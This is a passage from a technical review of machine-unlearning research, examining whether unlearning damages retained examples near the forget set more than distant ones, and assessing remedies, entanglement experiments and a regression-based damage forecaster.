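An experiment with celebrity portraits supports the same conclusion. Cheng and colleagues trained a model to sort faces into four classes by gender and smile, then made it forget part of one class, selected by age and whether the person wore glasses. Gradient ascent and DELETE both reduced accuracy on the rest of that class to 0%, while accuracy on the other three classes stayed above 97%. If damage depended only on distance between embeddings, some of the less similar faces in the class would probably still have been classified correctly.

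The pattern is weaker in text. Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier to label all sentences about LGBTQ people as normal, including toxic ones, and then tried to remove the effect of the wrong labels. The adjacent set was the non-toxic sentences about the same group, which also had the label "normal". SalUn reduced accuracy by 37 points on these sentences and by 7 points on other sentences. SCRUB, however, reduced accuracy slightly more on the other sentences (7.5 points) than on the adjacent ones (5.8 points). Adjacent examples are thus usually damaged more, but not under every method.

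### Better targets for the deleted pictures

If damage depends on proximity to the forget set, protecting the nearest retained examples should help more than protecting the same number of others. Several remedies use this idea, but few of the experiments test it by making this comparison.

Dolgova and Stich's remedy, Local Teacher Distillation, follows from their theory of target mismatch. It replaces random labels with an estimate of what a retrained model would predict for the deleted pictures.

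1. Compute embeddings with the original model and select the 1,000 retained pictures closest to the average forget embedding.
2. Train a small network, the teacher, on those pictures until it classifies 99% of them correctly.
3. Use the teacher to predict class probabilities for each deleted picture, and keep the three highest.
4. Train the original model on the retained pictures with their true labels and on the deleted pictures with the teacher's probabilities.

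With half the couches deleted, the model produced by Local Teacher Distillation scored 2.2 points below the reference on retained couches and 6.6 points below on unseen ones. It recognised 53.4% of the deleted couches, close to the reference's 47.4%. The procedure took about a seventh as long as retraining. At 90% deletion, the gap on retained couches was 23.2 points. Only fine-tuning had a smaller gap, at 6.8 points, but the fine-tuned model still recognised 60.2% of the deleted couches, compared with 11.4% after Local Teacher Distillation and 17.2% for the reference.

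The more informative test changes which pictures train the teacher.

| Teacher's training pictures | Deleted couches | Retained couches | Unseen couches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 53.4% | 97.4% | 43.0% |
| Random | 20.0% | 97.6% | 37.6% |
| Farthest | 15.9% | 96.2% | 37.8% |
| Retrained reference | 47.4% | 99.7% | 49.6% |

Using the nearest pictures made almost no difference to results on the retained couches. All three versions train the full model on every retained picture, which seems to be enough to protect performance on them, as the theory of relabelling with fine-tuning predicts. The model scored about 5 points higher on unseen couches with the nearest pictures, but the results varied by 4 to 6 points between runs.

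Using the nearest pictures clearly helped only on the deleted couches, where it brought accuracy much closer to the reference. Proximity may not be the reason. A random selection of 1,000 retained pictures would contain only about five couches, too few for a teacher to learn to predict "couch", and the random teacher's accuracy on the deleted pictures was 0.3%. The experiment supports choosing better targets, but it doesn't show that nearby retained pictures need special protection.

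Dolgova and Stich also tried using the labels of nearby pictures directly, without training a teacher. With 1,000 neighbours, accuracy on retained couches (98.1%) and unseen couches (42.0%) was similar to that with a teacher, but the model still recognised 67.1% of the deleted couches. The teacher therefore mainly helps the model forget the deleted couches.

### Anchoring neighbouring facts

Dahal and colleagues propose a remedy, NEDS. For each fact to forget, it searches the surrounding part of the database and selects the ten facts closest to it in meaning. It then applies NPO to the forget fact and ordinary training to the ten neighbours, which they call anchors.

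NEDS and plain NPO can be compared fairly only when they forget equally, and one pair of runs on Mistral-7B comes close. On fill-in-the-blank questions, both methods had a forgetting score of 0.995, where 1 means that the model's answers no longer overlap with the correct ones. The score for retained facts, which measures overlap with the correct answers, was 0.770 with NEDS and 0.657 with NPO. On Llama-3 in question-and-answer form, NPO scored higher on retained facts (0.938 versus 0.698 for NEDS), but it also forgot less, with a forgetting score of 0.635 versus 1.000 for NEDS.

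The Mistral result suggests that training on neighbours helps, but the original Mistral model's retention score was only 0.555, lower than its score after either kind of unlearning. Unlearning is unlikely to have taught the model these facts, so the score probably also reflects the form of the model's answers. This makes it harder to tell how much of the difference between NEDS and NPO comes from preserved knowledge.

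To test whether the anchors must be close, Dahal and colleagues replaced some of them with facts about random entities more than five links away. The retention score was 0.882 with the original anchors and 0.894 with 80% of them replaced. Distant anchors may therefore protect retained facts just as well, but the forgetting score makes this uncertain. It was only 0.06 to 0.09 in these runs, about the same as for the untouched Llama-3 model and far below the 1.000 in the main results. Either unlearning removed almost nothing in these runs, or the table reports the opposite quantity. In the first case, there was little damage to prevent, so the experiment can't show whether close anchors matter.

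A test on RWKU, a benchmark about real people and other entities, better supports the idea that damage is greatest near the forget set. Dahal and colleagues took the retain data only from general tests of reasoning, truthfulness, factual knowledge and fluency, not from facts close to the targets. Accuracy fell from 79.6% to 50.9% on the forget questions and from 90.7% to 57.7% on neighbouring questions, while scores for general factual knowledge and fluency barely changed. Neighbouring knowledge was therefore damaged much more than general knowledge when neither NEDS nor its training data protected it. However, the general tests came from the same benchmarks as the training data, so that protection, rather than distance from the targets, may explain part of the difference.

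### Reweighting the forget examples

The remedies above protect retained data. EGUP, the framework from *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2025), instead varies how strongly it unlearns each forget example. It averages the retain set's embeddings and calculates each forget example's cosine similarity to that average.

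The paper gives conflicting accounts of how much effort each forget example receives. According to the abstract, examples closer to retained knowledge receive more, but in the detailed algorithm, presented under the name EAGLE, they receive less. The algorithm calculates $\exp(-\cos)$ for each example and applies a softmax to these values to get weights that add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, two forget examples with cosines of 0.9 and 0.3 get weights of 0.42 and 0.58.

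If damage spreads to neighbours, forgetting the examples closest to retained data more aggressively should increase the damage. The rule in the abstract might still make sense if those examples are harder to forget, but it would mean accepting more damage. The rule in the algorithm fits the proximity claim better. Liu and colleagues justify it by arguing that a retrained model would still do well on a forget example that resembles retained data, so less forgetting is needed there. This is close to Dolgova and Stich's account of target mismatch.

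EGUP also adds a penalty meant to stop the unlearned model from moving further from the true answer than a retrained model would. The penalty is based on substitute answers written by a separate language model. For each forget question, it writes a plausible answer that the unlearned model might give if it had never learned the fact. For a TOFU question about the genre of an invented author who writes French literature, the substitute answer was "science fiction" and the retrained model answered "alternate history".

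Liu and colleagues added the framework to four unlearning methods and tested them on TOFU with three sizes of forget set, using Phi-1.5, a small language model. Model utility rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by at most 0.033. When they used NPO with a retain term to forget 5% of the authors, adding the framework raised utility from 0.416 to 0.426, compared with 0.477 for the retrained reference. Forget quality rose much more, from 0.09 to 0.79.

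These results don't test whether unlearning damages the nearest retained examples most, because utility is averaged over questions both near to and far from the forget set. They also combine reweighting with the penalty, so the gains may come from either. Distance from the average retain embedding is a crude measure of closeness to the retain set, since a forget example can be far from the average and still have a near-duplicate in the set.

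### Repairing adjacent data by projection

Cheng and colleagues' two-stage method treats adjacent and remote data separately. The first stage raises the forget loss $L_F$ while holding the remote loss near its original value. If $d$ is the change in the remote loss, the method minimises

$$-L_F + \lambda d + \frac{\mu}{2}d^2.$$

After each step, the method adds $\mu d$ to $\lambda$, so the penalty grows while the remote loss is too high. This stage leaves out the adjacent data because their gradients conflict with forgetting.

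The second stage repairs the adjacent data using the gradient of the adjacent loss, after removing the parts that would change the forget or remote loss to first order. Suppose the forget gradient is (1, 0, 0), the remote gradient is (0, 1, 0) and the adjacent gradient is (3, 2, 1). Only (0, 0, 1) remains, so the repair can change only the third weight. If the adjacent gradient were (3, 2, 0), nothing would remain and no repair would be possible. The more the adjacent gradient overlaps with the other two, the less this stage can repair the adjacent data.

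As the model relearned the adjacent pictures, it also began to recognise the forget pictures most similar to them again, even though the average forget loss was held steady, because the loss on less similar forget pictures rose. For example, two forget losses of 5 and 5 might become 0.1 and 9.9. The average is still 5, but the model probably classifies one of the pictures correctly again. Cheng and colleagues therefore add a Wasserstein penalty, which sorts the forget losses and compares them with the sorted losses from the end of the first stage.

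With this penalty, the model recognised none of the aquarium fish in the training data but 98.2% of the other fish. On unseen pictures, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 78.2% on other fish and from 85.3% to 81.1% on remote classes, so the remote classes lost more after the repair. Without the penalty, accuracy on unseen pictures of other fish was 87.0%, but the model also recognised 14.3% of unseen aquarium fish. Pictures of aquarium fish and similar pictures of other fish recovered together, which is evidence that they share structure in the model.

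The repair was less complete on the celebrity portraits. Accuracy on unseen adjacent faces fell from 89.9% to 75.1%, while accuracy on remote faces rose slightly.

Training on any damaged group would probably help it recover, so the repair's success doesn't prove that proximity caused the original damage. A stronger test would apply the same amount of repair to a random group of retained examples and compare the total damage.

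### Damage far from the forget set

Most of the damaged examples can be remote from the forget set even when its neighbours are damaged at a higher rate. In the fish experiment, SalUn made the model misclassify 48% of the adjacent training pictures and 14% of the remote ones. CIFAR-100 has 500 training pictures per class, so this comes to about 950 adjacent pictures and 6,500 remote ones. Almost nine in ten of the newly misclassified pictures were remote because the training set had far more remote pictures. But with DELETE, about seven in ten were adjacent.

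Damage can also be widespread in language models. Perplexity rose on unrelated passages in Su and colleagues' check. Liu and colleagues found that updates on one batch of forget examples raised the loss on other examples that the method had not yet used, which they describe as global drift. However, all of these examples came from the same forget set, so they may not have been far apart.

Ko and co-authors (2025) use the term "knowledge holes" for losses that standard benchmarks miss. These holes show that a model can score well on a benchmark and still be damaged, but they do not by themselves contradict the proximity claim. A broad benchmark may contain no questions near the forgotten material, so it could miss a hole there even if all the damage were local. The holes would count against the claim only if they were just as common among questions with low measured similarity to the forget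 set as among those with high similarity.

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) describes over-forgetting of queries related to the target by meaning and of queries with varied syntax. These findings suggest that more than one kind of distance matters, since a damaged query can be close to the forget set by one measure and far from it by another. Two questions about related facts can share almost no words, so a distance based on wording would place them far apart. Two questions about unrelated people can have the same sentence structure, which a distance based on topic or database links would miss.

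In *GONE*, for example, all the retained facts are far from the forgotten ones when distance is measured by links in the database. But they are about the same subjects, and their representations have an average cosine of 0.55 with those of the forget questions. If the gap between the quarters does reflect damage, comparing representations can detect a risk that measuring database distance does not.

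Almost any two examples are similar in some respect, so researchers who choose the distance measure after seeing the damage can always find one that supports the proximity claim. They need to fix the measure and the layer before unlearning, then compare near and distant examples with the same label, initial accuracy and degree of forgetting. The MNIST experiment avoids the shared label, but none of these experiments meets all the conditions. The evidence suggests that close neighbours are at higher risk under many methods, especially those that act directly on the forget set, but it doesn't show that distant examples are safe.

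## Does overlap cause damage, or only accompany it?

Many unlearning methods do more damage to retained examples close to the forget set than to distant ones, but the close examples often share a label or topic with the forget set, which could also explain the damage. To show that overlap is the cause, researchers have to vary only the overlap and see whether the damage changes. Zhao and colleagues chose forget sets with different amounts of overlap for the same model. Wybitul and colleagues kept the forget set fixed and trained models in which it overlapped with other knowledge to different degrees. Both designs change other things along with overlap, but the second leaves fewer alternative explanations.

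Researchers can also change the unlearning method, as Sondej and Yang (2025) do in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. Their method removes directions common to many representations before computing each update. But if a new method does less damage, interfering less with shared structure is only one possible reason.

### Three forget sets for one classifier

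Zhao and colleagues trained an image classifier on 45,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and ranked the pictures by their embeddings' distance from the average embedding. The 3,000 most distant pictures became the low-entanglement forget set. The medium and high sets, also 3,000 pictures each, came from further down the ranking. The low, medium and high sets had entanglement scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612.

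They judged each unlearned model with their tug-of-war score. The score is 1 if the model's accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets matches the retrained reference's, and it falls as any of the three gaps grows. They tuned each method separately for each forget set to get the best score. The table gives averages over three runs, or six for the two relabelling methods, SalUn and random relabelling. L1-sparse fine-tunes on the retain set with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero.

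| Method | Low entanglement | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.944 | 0.928 | 0.759 |
| SCRUB | 0.944 | 0.939 | 0.920 |
| Fine-tuning on retain data | 0.952 | 0.923 | 0.908 |
| L1-sparse | 0.945 | 0.926 | 0.836 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.941 | 0.920 | 0.800 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.929 | 0.887 | 0.766 |
| Influence unlearning | 0.928 | 0.890 | 0.744 |
| SalUn | 0.783 | 0.656 | 0.618 |
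| Random relabelling | 0.767 | 0.663 | 0.443 |

Every method scored lower on the high-entanglement set than on the low-entanglement one. Random relabelling dropped the most, by 0.324. SalUn had the second-lowest score on the high set, but its score on the low set was also low, and its drop of 0.165 was about the same as gradient ascent's. All the methods tested on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, also scored lower at high entanglement. However, random relabelling was not especially weak on these datasets. On CIFAR-100 it dropped by 0.090, slightly less than fine-tuning did.

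### The original model's score falls too

The first row of the table is a problem for the claim that overlap makes unlearning harder. The original model is the same in all three columns and has not undergone any unlearning, yet its score drops by 0.185. On Tiny-ImageNet, with the same type of network, the original model's score drops from 0.920 to 0.377.

The retrained reference causes this drop. It never trained on the forget pictures, and it correctly classifies 95.1% of those in the low set but only 77.3% of those in the high set. The original model correctly classifies nearly all the pictures in both sets. A method therefore has much more to change when it unlearns the high set, whether or not the change spreads to retained pictures.

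The reference probably does worse on the high set because of how Zhao and colleagues built the sets. In a classifier's last hidden layer, the pictures of each class form a cluster, and the clusters lie in different directions from the overall average. Pictures far from that average are usually clear examples of their class, while those near it lie between classes. Ranking by distance from the average therefore sorts the pictures by how typical they are as well as by overlap. The mean memorisation score, which measures how much the model's success on a picture depends on having trained on it, also rises from 0.084 in the low set to 0.390 in the high set.

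The results look different when each method is compared with the original model. On the low set, fine-tuning and SCRUB scored about the same as the original. On the high set, they beat it by 0.149 and 0.161 respectively. Only random relabelling fell clearly further behind the original as entanglement rose. This comparison doesn't cleanly measure difficulty either, because the original model leaves more room for improvement on the high set. But it shows how much of the trend comes from the choice of reference.

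The separate accuracies show where the relabelling methods lost their points.

| Forget set | Model | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Retrained reference | 95.1% | 100.0% | 84.0% |
| Low | SalUn | 88.4% | 91.4% | 75.8% |
| Low | Random relabelling | 81.1% | 95.4% | 77.5% |
| High | Retrained reference | 77.3% | 100.0% | 83.7% |
| High | SalUn | 40.7% | 100.0% | 81.3% |
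| High | Random relabelling | 31.7% | 91.9% | 72.3% |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that relabelling a forget picture causes the model to misclassify similar retained pictures. If so, retain accuracy should fall as overlap rises. With SalUn, retain accuracy rose by 8.5 points, and the lower tug-of-war score comes entirely from forgetting too much. With random relabelling, accuracy did fall by 3.5 points on the retain set and 5.2 on the test set, but most of the decline in its tug-of-war score also comes from the forget set, where the gap to the reference grew from 14.0 to 45.6 points.

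Retain accuracy fell more on Tiny-ImageNet. Between the low and high sets, it dropped from 98.9% to 80.4% for gradient ascent and from almost 100% to 82.4% for SalUn. But the amount of forgetting also differed greatly. After gradient ascent, the model still recognised 99.6% of the low set but only 68.0% of the high set. Such a difference is likely when each method is tuned to match the retrained reference, which recognised 92.2% of the low set and 37.8% of the high set. The extra damage may therefore result simply from forgetting more.

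Another result from the same paper counts against the entanglement score as an explanation of unlearning damage. The 3,000 least memorised CIFAR-10 images have an entanglement score of 21,134, about 13 times that of the "high" set, yet six of the eight methods reached a tug-of-war score above 0.9 on them.

The experiment shows that approximate methods have trouble matching retraining when the forget set consists of ambiguous pictures, but it provides little evidence on whether overlap harms retained data. A better version would use forget sets that the retrained reference model classifies equally well but that differ in how close they are to retained pictures. It would then compare the damage to retained data once each set had been forgotten to the same degree.

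### The same facts in different training texts

With language models, researchers can keep the facts and the unlearning method fixed and change only the text used to teach those facts. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma2-2B on facts about invented people. One version gave each fact its own short text, while the other combined several facts about a person in a single passage, including some the model would later have to forget. Both versions used three paraphrases of each text.

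They unlearned the chosen facts by gradient ascent or by task vectors, a method that trains a copy of the model to overfit the forget text and then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. For each model, they calculated the area under a trade-off curve, adjusted for the starting scores. An area of 0.5 means the model loses the facts it should keep about as fast as those it should forget.

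The area was generally around 0.6 or higher when each fact had its own text, but close to 0.5 when forget and retain facts shared a passage, except for gradient ascent with Llama2-7B on an extended version of TOFU. Putting each fact in a separate sentence of the passage made unlearning substantially more effective again.

The facts and the split between forget and retain sets did not change, so neither can explain the difference. Wu and colleagues suggest that shared wording ties the learning of the facts together, but their main experiments don't compare the models' embeddings or gradients, so they don't show which internal property changed. Training text also affects how well a model learns each set, which evidently matters too. Unlearning became easier when the model saw several paraphrases of the retained facts but only one version of the forget facts, and harder when this was reversed.

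### Separating biology from the rest of a model

Wybitul and colleagues changed the model more directly. They trained six language models, each with 254 million weights, on the same 3.7 billion or so tokens of English Wikipedia, and varied how far each one separated biology from other subjects. The forget set was the articles labelled as biology, about 3.7% of the tokens. Articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science formed an "adjacent" set for testing, and everything else was the retain set.

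They used selective gradient masking to separate biology, a method from *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025). In each of the model's 16 layers, one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units belong to a biology subnetwork. Training treats three groups of text differently.

| Text | Change to normal training | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Biology articles | updates outside the subnetwork set to zero | the subnetwork |
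| A random 10% of other text | subnetwork switched off | everything outside the subnetwork |
| The other 90% | none | all |

The biology rule steers new biology knowledge into the subnetwork, while switching the subnetwork off trains the rest of the model to work without it. Shilov and colleagues designed the technique so that a developer could remove the biology knowledge by deleting the subnetwork after training. Wybitul and colleagues kept the subnetwork and ran ordinary unlearning methods on the whole model.

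The six models used masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training steps. Spreading the masked steps throughout training would have separated biology strongly even at a low percentage, because a subnetwork that has begun to specialise also absorbs related unlabelled text. Shilov and colleagues measured this effect in a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They trained the model on data that included 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish, then deleted the Spanish subnetwork. The remaining network was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained with 965,000 Spanish tokens.

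The entanglement score, maximum mean discrepancy and sliced Wasserstein distance all showed biology moving away from the retain set as masking increased. The largest change came between 40% and 60% masking, so the models form two clusters, three with little separation and three with much more. The distance between the retain and adjacent sets also grew, but only by a quarter to a third as much. Ideally it would have stayed the same, because masking treats those two sets alike. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that the subnetwork absorbed some unlabelled biology from the adjacent articles.

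### Damage at equal forgetting

Wybitul and colleagues then applied RMU and two other unlearning methods to every model:

- Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) is a version of GradDiff that puts more weight on words the model predicts confidently.
- Weight-divergence regularisation (WDR) trains on the retain set while pushing the weights as a whole away from their original values. It never uses the biology text.

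They ran each method with four to six settings and five random seeds per setting, and compared the models at the point where the average loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.5. Damage here is the rise in loss from each model's starting point. The table compares the more separated cluster with the model without masking.

| Method | Rise in retain loss | Consistency across the six models | Adjacent subjects |
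|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | about 4 times smaller | same two clusters as the overlap measures | about 4 times smaller |
| RMU | about 4 times smaller | the 20% model does as well as the separated ones | no clear order |
| WDR | about 1.3 times smaller | error bars overlap | expected order, but error bars overlap |

The WGA result is the most convincing because the unmasked model had the most damage at every level of forgetting, and the benefit of masking extended to adjacent subjects, which no method used in training. For RMU, the fourfold difference is between very small numbers, since its retain losses were about a hundredth the size of WDR's. Wybitul and colleagues say that the differences on adjacent subjects under RMU may be too small for their experiment to detect.

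A weaker effect under WDR makes sense because the method uses no information about what to forget. The model loses biology knowledge only because the weights move and training on the retain data doesn't preserve it. Separation could still help a little, since retain data that have less in common with biology preserve less of that knowledge.

This experiment avoids the main faults of the CIFAR-10 comparison. The forget text is the same for all six models, so differences in typicality between forget sets can't explain the result. The comparison also holds the amount of forgetting constant.

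### What else the masking changed

Wybitul and colleagues conclude that entanglement is one cause of collateral damage, but they acknowledge that masking may also have changed other properties of the models. At least three such changes could reduce damage.

The most obvious confounder is where the model stores biology. Shilov and colleagues found that in their bilingual model, Spanish text mainly updated the Spanish subnetwork, even with masking turned off. If biology text behaves the same way, an unlearning step on it will mostly change weights that other subjects rarely use. The benefit could then come from where the knowledge is stored, and the distance between final-layer embeddings would merely change along with it.

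Whether this counts as a rival explanation depends on the definition of entanglement. Wybitul and colleagues define it broadly as shared representations, processing pathways or parameters, which includes location. Gradient measures also reflect location, since two gradients that act on different weights have an inner product of zero. However, the three measures in the experiment describe only representations, and the results don't show that reducing those scores would reduce damage.

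Masking also trains the model to work without the subnetwork. For the fully masked model, training switches the subnetwork off on a tenth of the non-biology text. The model may therefore tolerate damage to the subnetwork because of this training, even if biology and other subjects still have similar embeddings.

Finally, masking affects how well the models learn. Shilov and colleagues found that fully masked training, followed by deletion of the subnetwork, left general loss slightly higher than normal, about the same effect as a 5% cut in computation. The six models start with different losses, and a rise of 0.4 in biology loss may reflect different amounts of removed knowledge in a model that learned biology well and one that learned it poorly.

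The percentages of masked steps don't form an even scale either. The learning rate declined along a cosine curve, so the 20% model used masking only when its weights were changing very little. If the rate ended at zero, the last 20% of steps account for about 2% of the total learning rate over training, and the last 40% for about 12%. This may explain why the 20% and 40% models stayed close to the unmasked one. It also makes the RMU exception harder to explain, because the 20% model should be almost the same as the unmasked model but did as well as the heavily masked ones.

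Each level of masking also has only one trained model. The five seeds show how much unlearning varies from run to run, but not how much two models trained the same way would differ. If masking made no difference, the three most heavily masked models would still be the best three about one time in 20.

The experiment is therefore good evidence, for WGA in particular, that how a model organises its knowledge affects how much damage unlearning does. It is weaker evidence that overlap between representations is the reason. It also used small models and encyclopedia articles on general biology, and did not test hazardous knowledge.

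### An experiment to separate the explanations

Two extra kinds of model would help. One would use the same masking but send a random 3.7% of articles into the subnetwork instead of the biology articles. It would be trained to work without the subnetwork to the same extent and lose the same training efficiency, but biology would stay mixed with everything else. The other would have no subnetwork. Every article would update all the weights, and an added training penalty would push the representations of biology and other text apart.

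After unlearning biology from each model, the possible causes predict different amounts of damage relative to an ordinary model.

| Model | Overlap of representations | Location of biology | Side effects of masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology masked | less damage | less damage | less damage |
| Random articles masked | no change | no change | less damage |
| Representations pushed apart | less damage | no change | no change |

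Wybitul and colleagues have tested only the first row, where all three explanations make the same prediction. The third row is the hardest to set up, because a model could satisfy the penalty with a superficial change at the final layer, or could start storing biology in separate weights on its own. Researchers would need to measure overlap at the layers that unlearning changes and check which weights the biology gradients act on. They would also need several training runs of each kind, with similar starting losses on biology and on the retain set.

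The comparison should also include a model trained without biology articles. Wybitul and colleagues used the biology loss of such a model to decide when to stop unlearning, but they measured damage only against each model's starting point. Shilov and colleagues found that leaving biology out of training raised the loss on medicine, chemistry and earth science, and slightly lowered it on general subjects because more of the training went to them. Some of the measured damage to adjacent subjects may therefore be loss that retraining without biology would also have caused. The damage to general subjects would look slightly larger if it were measured against the retrained model.

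## Can damage be forecast before unlearning is run?

A measure of overlap can help forecast damage even if overlap is not the cause. A developer only needs the measure to rank the risks correctly and to take less work than running the unlearning and checking the result. The most direct attempt at this for language models is *PREUNLEARN*. Su and colleagues ran unlearning hundreds of times, measured the damage, and trained regression models to predict it from the texts alone. They call the resulting predictor an auditor.

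### One hundred forget sets

Clustering the Wikipedia passages produced ten topics of 202 to 3,276 passages each. From each topic, Su and colleagues drew ten forget sets of 50 passages, each with a separate evaluation set of 50 passages on the same topic. They unlearned every forget set separately in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, once each with gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, for a total of 600 runs. The learning rate and number of epochs stayed the same, so runs with the same model and method differ only in the forget set and the randomness of training.

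They then compared each unlearned model with the original. For Llama under gradient ascent, perplexity rose 5.20-fold on the forget set, 3.80-fold on other passages about the same topic, and 2.42-fold on other topics. The average increases followed this order for both models under all three methods, but varied greatly in size. Gradient ascent multiplied Qwen's perplexity on the forget set by 12.85, while NPO and UNDIAL multiplied forget-set perplexity by only 1.05 to 1.65.

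Auditing forget sets is worthwhile only if some do more harm than others. Su and colleagues report that the effect for Llama under gradient ascent varied by a factor of 2.15 across the 100 forget sets. However, the paper also gives 2.15, which is 5.20 divided by 2.42, as the spread between the forget set and other topics, so one of the two may be a copying error. Their maps of average damage for every pair of topics under NPO and UNDIAL are better evidence. They show that forgetting some topics did more harm to the rest, and that some topics were more easily harmed.

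Some of the same-topic damage may be intended forgetting. Ten forget sets of 50 passages would need 500 distinct passages to avoid overlap, but the smallest topic has only 202, so the sets must share passages. In that topic, the forget set of one dataset and the evaluation set of another would share about 12 passages, a quarter of each set. Su and colleagues define same-topic damage to exclude forgotten passages, but their stated sampling rule separates the forget and evaluation sets only within one dataset. If they did not remove the shared passages before measuring, the same-topic figures are too high.

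### The damage ratio

A forget set that the model forgets more thoroughly will usually do more damage. To allow for this, Su and colleagues predict a ratio for each pair of a forget set and an evaluation set:

$$\rho = \frac{\log(\text{perplexity after} / \text{perplexity before}) \text{ on the evaluation set}}{\log(\text{perplexity after} / \text{perplexity before}) \text{ on the forget set}}.$$

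The logarithm of a perplexity ratio is the rise in average loss per token. The damage ratio is therefore the rise in loss on the evaluation set divided by the rise on the forget set. A value of 0 means no damage, 1 means that loss rose equally on both sets, and a value above 1 means that it rose more on the evaluation set.

For Llama under gradient ascent, the logarithms of 5.20, 3.80 and 2.42 are 1.649, 1.335 and 0.884. The damage ratio is 1.335 / 1.649 = 0.81 for the same topic and 0.884 / 1.649 = 0.54 for other topics. Both ratios are calculated from averages, so they only approximate the average ratio across individual pairs.

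The damage ratio is closely related to gradient alignment. After one tiny step of gradient ascent, it equals $g_F \cdot g_R / \|g_F\|^2$, the damage per unit of forgetting in the first-order rule, with $g_R$ computed on the evaluation set instead of the retain set. The auditor is therefore meant to predict from text alone a ratio that gradients would give directly for the first step. Over a whole run, which here had about 60 weight updates, the damage ratio can differ from this first-step value.

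Forecasting damage requires knowing how much the developer wants the model to forget, as well as the damage ratio. With a ratio of 0.54, a fivefold rise in perplexity on the forget set implies a rise of $5^{0.54} = 2.4$ times on the evaluation set, and a doubling implies a rise of 1.5 times. This calculation assumes that the ratio stays constant during unlearning, but the auditor learned only from runs that lasted five epochs.

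The multiple-choice check on Llama under gradient ascent shows how much the ratio depends on the measure of damage. The last column gives each drop in accuracy divided by the drop on the forget set.

| Passages | Perplexity ratio | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Damage ratio, perplexity | Damage ratio, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% | 1 | 1 |
| Same topic | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% | 0.78 | 0.39 |
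| Other topics | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% | 0.52 | 0.31 |

Damage to answers was more concentrated on the forget set than damage to perplexity. This may be because gradient ascent makes the model worse at predicting encyclopedia prose in general, which raises perplexity everywhere without removing many facts. Accuracy also fell only 0.7 points more for the same topic than for other topics. The check is therefore much stronger evidence that damage differs between the forget set and everything else than that it declines steadily with distance.

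### How the auditor works

Su and colleagues describe each pair with 80 numbers, all calculated before unlearning. Some describe a property of the forget set or the evaluation set alone, such as passage length, vocabulary variety, or how tightly its embeddings cluster. Others compare the two sets, for example by the distance or cosine between their centroids, or by dividing the evaluation set's average word count by the forget set's. The embeddings come from a separate sentence encoder, and the auditor has no access to the target model's gradients.

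They trained three kinds of regression model on these features:

- Ridge regression predicts a weighted sum of the features and penalises large weights.
- A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data.
- XGBoost adds decision trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

The first test used nine of the ten topics. Su and colleagues trained the auditor on forget sets from eight topics, predicted the damage from forget sets in the ninth, and repeated this until each of the nine had been held out once. The second test used the tenth topic, which they had kept out of all training.

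The leave-one-topic-out test is easier than it looks, because the same evaluation sets appear in training and testing. If performance on one evaluation set drops sharply whatever the model forgets, a regression model can identify that set from its features and predict heavy damage again, without using the set's distance from the new forget set. Such predictions would still help a developer who checks every request against the same evaluation sets, but a high score in this test is not, by itself, evidence that overlap predicts damage.

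### How accurate are the forecasts?

The usual measure of accuracy here is $R^2$, the share of the variation in damage ratios that the forecast explains. A perfect forecast scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. The table gives the lowest and highest $R^2$ among the three regression models. The last column shows how the best model in the leave-one-topic-out test performed on the held-out topic.

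| Model | Method | Leave one topic out | Held-out topic | Held-out topic, earlier winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Gradient ascent | 0.75–0.82 | 0.57–0.71 | 0.57 |
| Llama | NPO | 0.55–0.82 | 0.54–0.58 | 0.56 |
| Llama | UNDIAL | 0.76–0.85 | 0.61–0.87 | 0.82 |
| Qwen | Gradient ascent | 0.79–0.87 | 0.26–0.75 | 0.50 |
| Qwen | NPO | 0.34–0.53 | 0.39–0.69 | 0.51 |
| Qwen | UNDIAL | 0.62–0.83 | 0.86–0.89 | 0.87 |

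The last column is the most realistic, because a developer has to choose a regression model before seeing the damage. The choice can matter a lot. For Qwen under gradient ascent, the random forest and XGBoost both scored about 0.87 in the first test, but 0.50 and 0.26 on the held-out topic. Ridge regression, the weakest of the three in the first test, scored 0.75 on the held-out topic.

Damage from UNDIAL was the easiest to predict. Su and colleagues call NPO the hardest, which fits most of the results, although NPO and gradient ascent were equally hard to predict on Llama in the leave-one-topic-out test. The held-out results come from ten forget sets on a single topic. In three of the six settings, the best score was higher on that topic than in the first test, so the results could easily differ on another topic.

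A forecast based only on whether two sets share a topic would be much less accurate than the random forest. For Llama under gradient ascent, the reported error and $R^2$ imply that the damage ratios have a standard deviation of about 0.14. If a tenth of the pairs share a topic, predicting a ratio of 0.81 for those pairs and 0.54 for the rest would give an $R^2$ of roughly 0.3, compared with 0.82 for the random forest.

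The random forest's typical error in that setting was 0.062. With a damage ratio of 0.54 and a 5.20-fold rise on the forget set, an error of that size in either direction puts the rise on the evaluation set between 2.2-fold and 2.7-fold. This is accurate enough to tell severe damage from slight damage, but candidates with similar forecasts could easily rank in the opposite order when their actual damage is measured.

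### Centroid distance and the other features

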